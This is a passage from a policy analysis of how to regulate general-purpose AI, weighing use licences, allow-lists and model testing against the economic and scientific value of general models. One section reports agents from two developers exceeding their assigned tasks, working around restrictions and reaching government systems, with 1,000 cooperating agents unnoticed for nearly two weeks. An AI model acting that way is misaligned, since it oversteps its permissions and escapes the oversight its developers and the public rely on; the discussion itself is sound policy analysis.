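Like Gebru and Torres, Wang and colleagues consider a defined use easier to test. Evaluators of general models test broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores on these often predict real performance poorly. In the Utah trial, officials could ask whether a doctor would have renewed the same prescription, a question that nobody can ask about a general assistant as a whole.

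The argument is convincing for the harms that Wang and colleagues emphasise. It is weaker for hacking and weapons, because the danger comes from an ability that the model has in every product. Regulators can also measure more than a model's size. Testers can check whether it breaks into practice networks, and the result is a reasonable guide to the risk of hacking in particular.

### What a licence for each use would miss

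Use licences cover only the purposes that companies declare, so they don't address undeclared misuse, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The Utah contract, for example, doesn't govern how another chatbot answers a question about nerve agents. A regulator would need a separate rule for such dangers, and the natural one is a deny-list that applies to the model or to everything built on it.

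Licensing the sale of a product can also miss a developer's own use of its model. By the time a company seeks a licence to sell, it may have used the model for months to write code and run experiments. A regulator could treat this internal work as a use and license it too, but few existing licences for professional work would cover it.

Use licences also do little about copied weights, for the reason Howard gave. Open-weight models don't even have to be stolen, and a hobbyist who downloads one has no product to license and no need to deal with a regulator. A licensing requirement would still usefully stop the hobbyist from opening an AI pharmacy, but not from writing malware.

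Regulators would also need the time and staff to assess each use. Utah told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals for AI trials in healthcare and asked for help evaluating them. The Doctronic trial covers one task and was still in its first phase about seven months after it began. If each of the 40 needed as much attention, a small office would soon fall behind, even before it assessed any uses outside healthcare.

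Broader licences might reduce this burden. Regulators license doctors after years of training and examinations, and can later revoke the licence, but they do not list the tasks it permits. Utah's slides include a licence of this type for AI as a long-term option, with federal evaluation in place of medical school and a state-monitored "digital residency". Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News he thinks the state has in effect already given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards like those for human doctors.

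A broad licence would suit general-purpose AI much better than a list of tasks, but a regulator may learn less from examining an AI than from examining a person. Someone who passes medical exams and completes a residency has probably also learned when to ask for help. A model can score very well on the same exams and still fail at something any junior doctor would get right, so the regulator would have to test it in a much wider range of situations.

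### Agents that left their assigned scope

The most serious evidence against relying on deployment-level bounds alone came in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, in some cases by working around restrictions and reaching government systems.

Agents that leave a test environment may do so before there is any product to license, so even a perfect system of use licences would not have prevented these cases. The cases also show that writing down what an agent is allowed to do does not stop it from doing other things. If an agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task, the restriction has to hold even when the agent tries to get around it. If OpenAI, with full access to its own records, could overlook its 1,000 cooperating agents for nearly two weeks, a regulator who relies on monthly reports may learn of a breach far too late.

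Deployment-level bounds can still work, and they depend less on a system's good behaviour when the actions open to it are fewer and simpler. The agents in these cases had tools that could do many different things, such as running code on a networked computer. Doctronic's AI can affect the outside world mainly by sending a renewal to a pharmacy, and it could do little else by that route even if it tried.

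Singapore's government took this approach in its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses for agents, limit the tools and data each agent can reach, and decide when a person must approve an action. For instance, an agent that arranges meetings might be able to read calendars but not send payments. Such limits are resource bounds, and a company can enforce them with ordinary permissions.

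Limiting an agent's tools is sound advice, but it makes a general agent less useful. Someone who wants an assistant to run a software project has to let it execute code, and code can do almost anything the computer allows. A company can put the agent on an isolated machine, but isolation can fail. Limits on tools therefore work better for narrow agents than for the general ones that worry people most.

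### Testing the model without a task list

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal system for testing advanced models. Neither system would require developers to list permitted tasks. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's proposal provision by provision.

Under OpenAI's plan, companies would evaluate their models for severe dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, misalignment, and progress towards AI that improves itself. They would add safeguards and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the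 evaluation. Independent auditors would check each large developer every year.

Khan objects that much of the plan depends on methods that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and the plan does not define "severe risk". CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it was evaluating. The plan would also override state laws, so Congress could remove rules that work before their replacements were ready.

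Khan compares Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. But aviation inspectors check a design against particular requirements, as Khlaaf pointed out, while inspectors of a general model can test only for the dangers they have thought of.

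Both plans resemble a mild deny-list for models. Models are tested for certain named dangers, but developers don't have to prove that a dangerous ability is absent. OpenAI's plan could not become a de facto ban, because a developer may release its model whatever CAISI finds. Its deadline also prevents the kind of indefinite delay that held up genetically modified crops in Europe, but it means an understaffed agency would have almost no effect. Anthropic's plan is enforceable, so it could halt releases if the government set a test that no model could pass. Even then, a developer would have a test result to study and a fault to try to fix, which California's utilities never had.

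OpenAI's evaluation would come before release, so it would do little about an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's plan would cover such an agent only if "deployment" included use inside the company.

A government could combine model tests with licences for high-stakes uses. It would test whether a model helps with weapons and hacking, which no use licence covers, and use licences to address wrong doses and bad legal claims, which no test of a general model can settle. A general assistant could stay on sale under both requirements if the government accepted evidence about safeguards and left ordinary uses alone. This would not satisfy ControlAI, because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

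## How much economic value depends on generality?

A rule that required a license for every use of AI, or limited models to a list of tasks, would deprive people of whatever part of AI's value depends on generality. Part of that value comes from spreading the cost of training one model across thousands of tasks. Another part comes from rare tasks that nobody would build a product for, such as turning a parish council's handwritten minutes into a spreadsheet. The rest comes from work that needs several skills at once, as when a designer reads a client's brief, draws a floor plan and renders a picture of the finished room.

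An allow-list would affect these sources of value differently. A deployment-level list would preserve most of the savings from shared costs, since many narrow products can run on one general model. A model-level list would end the sharing, because each model could serve only its listed tasks. Both versions would exclude rare tasks. A deployment-level list might still allow jobs that combine skills if the regulator accepted a whole job, such as "design a bathroom", as a single task.

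Sharing one model across many tasks makes each extra task very cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. A 500-word letter takes roughly 700 tokens, so writing it costs about three cents, plus the cost of reading the request and any reasoning beforehand. At that price, someone can ask for help with a task that will come up once in their life. No company could recover the cost of building a separate product for such a task.

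### How widely people spread their use

For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Software matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, without showing researchers individual conversations.

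The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, down from 24% in November 2025. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in the November data. On the API, the top ten tasks made up 33% of use, up from 28% in August 2025. So about four-fifths of the use of a general assistant is outside its ten most common tasks, while use by businesses that automate work is more concentrated.

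Use of Claude.ai has recently spread across more tasks, partly for mundane reasons. Programmers were moving to the API, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The API figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's coding agent splits a job into many small calls that the software labels as different tasks.

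Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, but this does not show that regulators could copy the list and allow everything on it. The software sorts conversations into a fixed catalogue, so it cannot record a kind of task that the catalogue lacks. The entries are also much too broad for an allow-list. One of O*NET's tasks for medical scientists is "Write and publish articles in scientific journals", which would permit an article on making a virus more infectious.

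The June edition sorted what people took away from their conversations into more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11% (Anthropic, 2026). It also found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Many people can need help with a task that each of them rarely does, and a general assistant saves them from finding and learning a new product for something they do once a year.

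OpenAI's data cover far more people than Anthropic's but use broader categories. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on plans that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that in OpenAI's large 2025 study, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, guidance made up 28.3% of conversations, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Together, these three categories covered about 78% of conversations. Their breadth helps explain why use looks so concentrated compared with Anthropic's figures, since "writing" includes tasks as different as wedding speeches and insurance claims.

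The mix also depends on the product. Gizmodo reported from the same study that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in Anthropic's February sample. Work accounted for 27% of ChatGPT use in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI found that people at work were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task as people using it outside work, who mostly asked questions. An allow-list would fit work use better, because it is much easier to list outputs such as sales reports in a licence than to list the questions people may ask.

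### What a licence for every task would cost

An example shows how much depends on the price of a licence. Suppose people use an assistant for 1,000 tasks that are together worth $1 billion a year, and each task's value is proportional to 1/rank, so the second task is worth half as much as the first and the tenth a tenth as much. The sum of 1/rank from 1 to 1,000 is about 7.49, so the top task is worth about $134 million a year and the task at rank r is worth about $134 million divided by r.

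If a licence costs $5 million a year per task, companies will license only the tasks worth at least that much, which are the first 26. Those tasks hold about 51% of the gross value, and the rest is lost. If a licence costs $0.5 million, companies will license 267 tasks, which hold about 82% of the value.

Measured use is less concentrated than the 1/rank rule implies. Under that rule, the ten most valuable tasks hold 39% of total value. This is fairly close to the top ten tasks' 33% share of use on Anthropic's API, but about twice their 19% share on Claude.ai. If value instead falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/rank^a, it matches the Claude.ai share when a is about 0.74 with 1,000 tasks or about 0.82 with 3,000.

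| How $1 billion is spread | Licence costs $5 million | Licence costs $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, top ten hold 39% | 26 tasks licensed, 51% of value kept | 267 tasks licensed, 82% kept |
| 1,000 tasks, top ten hold 19% | 22 tasks licensed, 27% kept | About 510 tasks licensed, 81% kept |
| 3,000 tasks, top ten hold 19% | 18 tasks licensed, 24% kept | About 300 tasks licensed, 57% kept |

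Expensive licences eliminate much more value when use is spread across many tasks, because few tasks are then valuable enough to justify the fee. Cheap licences preserve most of the value if there are 1,000 tasks, but only a little over half if there are 3,000. A deny-list rule requiring one approval for the whole assistant, at the same $5 million, would cost 0.5% of the total value.

These results rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The number of conversations is a poor measure of value, since one conversation may save a company $10,000 and another may be worth almost nothing. The results also depend heavily on the size of the market. If the same 1,000 tasks were worth $100 billion a year, even the least valuable would be worth about $13 million, and companies would license all of them at $5 million each. People could also do some of the unlicensed tasks with ordinary software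 or by hand, so not all of their value would be lost.

However, sellers collect only part of the value they create. If a company could charge users a fifth of what its assistant was worth to them, only five of the 1,000 tasks would justify a $5 million licence, and about 30% of the gross value would remain. This problem would be worst for personal use, where people often pay nothing.

### Jobs that need several skills

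The best evidence on multi-skill work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 projects that clients might pay a freelancer to do. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and are worth more than $140,000 in total.

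In one project, the AI must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only the voice-over. In another, it is given a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and must produce an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

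When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the scores Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Some of the rise comes from the resources the agents were given, as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Tight limits on time, tools or spending would therefore reduce this value, even if regulators didn't restrict the tasks.

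The results do not prove that an assistant must be general to be useful in this way. Each project has one purpose, so a company could, for example, apply for a licence to sell bathroom designs. Mazeika and colleagues' projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so licensing whole jobs might take dozens of licences, while licensing single tasks would take thousands. This is a good reason to define an allow-list's entries by job.

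It would help much less under a model-level rule. To design a bathroom from a scanned plan and a client's note, a model has to read ordinary language, interpret photographs, understand space and use several programs. A model with those abilities could do many other jobs, so it would fail the rule.

The savings are smaller than one would expect from the headline score. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5. If a later model used the full $150 on every attempt and succeeded 41.3% of the time, each accepted project would cost about $363. The human work cost $633 on average, but the median was $200, so a freelancer could be cheaper for a typical small project. The model's real cost may be considerably lower, because some attempts may not reach the cap and Anthropic has since cut its prices.

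Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

The benchmark leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to people, which makes AI look more capable across the economy than it is. It also leaves out back-end programming, where AI is strong, because judges could not easily evaluate it in a browser. Finishing a separate project is also easier than doing someone's whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none of them met the standard Epoch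 AI expects of an employee.

### Where narrow models do better

A bounded-operation requirement would sacrifice little economic value if narrow models could do the common tasks at least as well as general ones. For some tasks they clearly can, as chess engines and AlphaFold show. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* adds the examples of speech recognition and image generation systems. Aguirre notes that such systems can be superhuman at their own task but may have odd weaknesses because they are narrow.

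Narrow models are also cheaper when a company repeats one task very often. Suppose a company sorts ten million customer messages a day, each 200 tokens long. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, reading them would cost $16,000 a day, so the company would have a strong reason to train a small model for the job. A model that can only sort messages into 20 folders could easily meet a bounded-operation requirement.

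People already choose cheaper models for easier work. Anthropic reported in March that Claude.ai users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. This suggests that many everyday tasks need much less ability than the best model has, but it is only indirect evidence for narrow models because the alternatives were smaller general ones.

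Anthropic's Fable 5.2 page lists hacking benchmark scores of 61% for OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, and 76.3% for Anthropic's own broader model, Claude Mythos 5.2. These scores don't show that the broader model is better, because each company's scores came from a different set of tasks. A useful test would give both kinds of model the same tasks and count the full cost of each, including the cost of building a narrow model for every task where people want help.

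General models are most useful for rare tasks, where nobody has the data or the customers to justify a separate system. Narrow models do best on common tasks, where volume is high, the input has a predictable form and a company can measure success. An allow-list would therefore preserve the uses where generality matters least.

Even at the top, broad knowledge sometimes helps, as with Drexler's translation service or an AI bathroom designer that has to understand whatever the client writes. Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments suggest that developers may be able to remove some knowledge from a model cheaply, but removing everything outside one job is a very different task.

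### Broad automation or better tools?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the strongest economic argument for breadth. It argues that automating ordinary work would be worth much more than automating research, although many AI executives expect the main benefits to come from faster science. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

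These figures may be too low because the benefits of research spread to companies that never paid for it. But Epoch AI argues that even if research drives all improvements in efficiency, a given percentage increase in research spending raises output only half as much as the same increase in labour. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust, though it relies on evidence from a time when people did all the research at human speed.

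If Epoch AI is right, a rule that spared scientific tools and blocked everything else would lose most of AI's economic value. But broad automation doesn't have to come from one general system. A bookkeeping program, a call-centre agent and a contract drafter could each automate a lot of labour under separate licences. However, Epoch AI's forecast depends on AI steadily taking over more kinds of work, and a rule that charged for each new task would slow each step of that expansion.

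AI may automate research sooner than Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research completely, but AI already does a substantial part of Anthropic's research. This evidence is limited, because AI has not taken over that research completely and AI research needs less laboratory work than medicine does.

Aguirre believes people can get "(almost) everything" they want from AI without AGI. In *Engineering the future*, he argues that doctors and scientists need powerful tools, and that humanity doesn't need "a million digital geniuses" in a data centre. He expects the AI industry to stay enormous, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised. His claim supports a limit on the most capable autonomous systems but not an allow-list, because the tools he describes include general chatbots that answer questions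 on any subject.

He gives examples to support his claim but doesn't estimate how much people would lose, and the loss has probably grown since he published it. In March 2025 his gate would have blocked almost no paid work, because even seven months later the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects. An agent that completes 41.3% of them, across architecture, animation and data analysis, is the kind of general, expert and autonomous system he wants the gate to block.

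The economist Daron Acemoglu also prefers tools, for a different reason. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) evaluates technologies by whether they make human skills more valuable, using electricians as an example. A better cable stripper helps electricians do the same work faster, which may raise or lower the value of their skills. A robot that installs cable makes those skills obsolete. Fibre optics gave electricians new work that required new expertise, and the paper considers only this kind of technology unambiguously good for workers.

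Acemoglu and colleagues think AI companies neglect pro-worker tools because automation pays better and the field is preoccupied with AGI. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls this neglect a market failure. On a panel that MIT Sloan described, Acemoglu said AGI was "the enemy of pro-worker AI". The panel argued that general-purpose models are a poor fit for electricians, teachers and plumbers, who need data from their own field and tools suited to their work.

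This is a convincing account of what makes a good product, but it doesn't show that the underlying model should be narrow. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he wanted a tool that reliably distils the best research in a field and lets the user question it. Such a tool would have a narrow purpose but take in a very wide range of material, so it would probably be easiest to build on a general model. A deployment-level bound would suit it well.

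Acemoglu and colleagues do not ask for a ban either. They want governments to encourage the tools that companies neglect, through nine policies that include grants, prizes, tax changes, stronger competition law, and looser occupational licensing so that workers with AI could take on more tasks. A bounded-operation requirement would instead block the systems that companies favour, in the hope that investment would shift to the neglected tools. Some of it probably would, but some might leave AI altogether.

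Acemoglu and Epoch AI both tie the largest economic gains from AI to very general systems. Acemoglu told Fortune that truly huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", while Epoch AI thinks broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than today. They disagree about how soon such systems will arrive and whether automating so much work is a good aim. Someone who wants only moderate gains can accept bounds and give up little, but someone who expects explosive growth would give up much more.

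### What users and companies have gained so far

Current gains are large in some places and hard to find in others. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing users with non-users, who may differ in other ways.

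However, Anthropic is not a typical company. Its staff know the technology unusually well, it has reorganised its work around AI, and it sells the product. Even there, people have become the bottleneck, and generality adds less value when nobody has time to check the results. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and employees outside technical roles would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

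Other users report gains too. Of about 9,700 people surveyed for Anthropic's June report, 86% said AI made them faster, 82% said it widened the scope of their work and 69% said it improved quality. Only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. The respondents were regular Claude users, about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, and only 12% were women, so the results don't represent workers in general.

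In its report on the 2025 ChatGPT study, Gizmodo noted other research in which companies were largely failing to earn a meaningful return on their AI investments. That research is more than a year old and predates most of what agents can do now. It still matters because a company that earns nothing from AI will not pay for a licence, however much its employees like using it.

AI can be valuable even when companies earn poor returns from it. Most ChatGPT use is personal, and someone who uses it to understand a medical letter or settle a dispute with a landlord adds nothing to any company's profits. Economic statistics miss most of this benefit, which comes largely from the wide range of questions a general assistant can answer. It would also be the hardest benefit to preserve under task licences.

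### Harms that a restriction might avoid

Losing the economic value of general AI matters only if that value was worth having, and general AI also does economic damage. The most common example is the fear of losing work. In Anthropic's survey, 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

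A bounded-operation requirement would prevent some of these losses but probably not most of them. Narrow AI can also replace people, and high-volume jobs such as answering billing questions are easy to automate and to describe in a licence. Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI, though AI would take over fewer jobs entirely. A per-task licence might push companies towards replacing workers, because the most common tasks would earn back the fee first, while the rare tasks where AI could help a worker handle an unusual day would go unlicensed.

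The choice looks different if progress is very fast. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. As long as AI no more than doubles the normal rate of growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, but society is also far richer, so a government could compensate the losers. A limit on general AI would prevent both the damage and the wealth, which makes it attractive mainly to people who doubt that governments would share the gains.

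Aguirre also worries about AI that persuades, impersonates or captures attention, and about power concentrating in a few companies. A limit on generality would do little about social media feeds, which already hold people's attention with narrow algorithms. It would do more about chatbots that build a relationship with a user across every subject. Expensive licences could concentrate power further, because a large company can pay $5 million for each of 20 tasks, while a start-up may not be able to afford even one. A regulator could reduce that problem by charging small companies less, but they would still have to pay to assemble the evidence.

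## What research would be lost or kept?

A bounded-operation requirement would spare the AI tools that scientists have relied on longest, because each does one job. But general models produced most of AI's mathematics in 2026, and the requirement would put that work at risk. How much science would lose depends partly on whether people or bounded systems could have reached the same results a few years later.

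### Tools with one job

Google DeepMind, AlphaFold's developer, could fill in the licence form almost as easily as the developer of a chess program. AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts a three-dimensional structure, and simple code can reject any other input or output. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years, whereas the public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions. Google DeepMind counted more than three million users in over 190 countries by late 2025, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

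Weather forecasting fits the form just as well. The input is the recent state of the atmosphere, the output is its state a few hours later, and the program repeats this step until the forecast reaches ten days. In a 2023 comparison by Google DeepMind, its GraphCast model was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The Centre reported that the AI model did up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

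Even a model-level allow-list would have permitted both of these tools. But one was trained on an archive of protein structures and the other on an archive of past weather. Both archives took decades to build, and few fields have anything similar. A rule that allowed only such tools would limit AI mainly to fields that already have very good data.

### Proofs from general models

In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the bit that most affects the answer, and the conjecture guarantees that such a bit exists until the answer is nearly settled. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis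 conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, does not know how much credit belongs to PSI's system and how much to Anthropic's model.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined, also came from a large language model. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts checked the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish the result. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission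 passed, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

OpenAI has given more detail about its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which showed that the standard equations for fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When one group unexpectedly solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from other work and gave them that solution. A group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, having produced about 130 billion tokens. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, that output would cost $5.2 million, so a tight resource bound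 would have prevented this proof whatever tasks the rule allowed.

Most of OpenAI's mathematics needed far less. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the Lean proof checker, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

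OpenAI and PSI could have declared nearly all of these tasks in advance, because mathematicians had already written the questions down. Of all the uses of a general model, mathematics may be the most like chess. A company could declare that its system takes a formal statement and returns a proof, and code could discard anything that Lean rejects. The company would have to build this filter carefully, since Lean has had at least one bug that affected its reliability, and Xena recommends extra tests for AI-written Lean code.

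A filter like this would also remove much of what researchers need. Douglas and colleagues note that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether it proves the announced theorem. That takes explanation in ordinary language. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to reconstruct one of its central claims. A bounded prover would have given her the proof without helping her understand it.

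Some research has no clear task to declare at the start. Harvard (2026) reported that the physicist Andrew Strominger had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together, before he and his colleagues took it to ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and a more powerful internal model. He said that at one moment it felt like "working with a creative person". An applicant for a licence would have had to predict where that conversation would go.

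### Proteins designed by a language model

The protein results are the easiest to compare with narrow AI, because specialised design tools already exist. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, and every target had at least one success. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised tool, reported a 19% success rate, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

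With 322 designs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the two figures come from different experiments, and RFdiffusion dates from 2023. Reported success rates for BindCraft, a newer specialised tool, range from 10% to 100% depending on the target.

GPT-6 models did better at changing proteins that already worked. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound successfully. On MotifBench, a computer test in which a protein must contain a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, an older specialised tool. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models may therefore soon overtake specialised ones, but nobody has yet confirmed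 the MotifBench result in a laboratory.

"Design a small protein that attaches to this target" is a suitable entry for an allow-list, and a bounded tool could do the work today. For now, a rule against general models would do little harm to this kind of research. Researchers would mainly lose the convenience of describing what they want in ordinary language.

Which of these results a rule would have prevented depends on its form:

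| Result | Model-level allow-list | Deployment-level allow-list | Safety case required before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and AI weather forecasts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a short safety case |
| Aaronson–Ambainis, Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes proofs | Prevented | Allowed if the list includes proving stated theorems | Prevented until someone can write the safety case |
| Strominger's work with a chat model | Prevented | Probably prevented | Prevented until someone can write the safety case |
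| GPT-6 protein designs | Prevented, though specialised tools remain | Allowed, perhaps with a check for toxins | Prevented until someone can write the safety case |

The effect on research also depends on when the rule applies. OpenAI was still training its model when the agents solved Navier–Stokes, so a licence for products on sale would not have covered that work.

### Is the loss only a delay?

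Aguirre's argument that people can wait for the benefits of AI is strongest for pure mathematics, because a theorem is just as true if it is proved in 2036 instead of 2026. But the argument depends on someone still finding the theorem without general AI.

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof supports that assumption. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that people would "very likely" have found a proof "with some more years". Four Stanford researchers had settled a special case only that August, and PSI's proof builds on ideas mathematicians had already published.

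Other problems might have waited much longer, because experts who are able to solve a problem may still not find the time for decades. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem about quantum games and left the strong version open. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it remained one of his favourite problems and that he always meant to return to it, but OpenAI's model solved it first.

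Researchers may also be looking for the wrong answer. The time needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, but for decades nobody knew the exact value of ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson had not expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Without general AI, this result could have been delayed for a very long time.

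It is harder to tell whether a bounded AI system could have found these proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is impressive for a system with one task, but those problems are far easier than a Millennium Prize problem. AlphaProof also learned from problems that Gemini, a general model, had translated into Lean. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. If either company had stopped work, the proof would have been delayed by less than a day. But both companies used general models, so the coincidence doesn't show what would happen if a rule stopped all such models.

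Researchers could directly test whether a bounded system can replace a general one by training two models with the same computing power, one on everything and the other only on mathematics, code and enough English to read a question. They would then give both models the same budget and the same list of unsolved problems, since the answers to solved ones could be in the training data. If the mathematics model solved nearly as many, a bounded system would be a good substitute. If it failed mostly on problems that needed ideas from physics or other fields, researchers would know what generality adds.

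They should then repeat the test each year, because a single result cannot distinguish delay from permanent loss. Suppose general models would produce 100 results this year, and bounded systems would reach 60 of them after two years and the other 40 after six. The average delay would be 3.6 years, and no result would be permanently lost. But if bounded systems never reached the last ten, those ten would be lost for as long as the rule lasted, unless people found them unaided. If the share of results that bounded systems have reached levels off well below 100%, that is evidence of lasting loss rather than the delay suggested by a share that keeps rising towards 100%.

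The historical record cannot show how well a purely mathematical model would perform if it were trained with millions of dollars of computing, because nobody had a reason to build one while general models were improving so fast. A ban on general models would give developers that reason. But a strict limit on computing power, such as the one in the American bill's pause, could also block the bounded replacement if that model were large enough.

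### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

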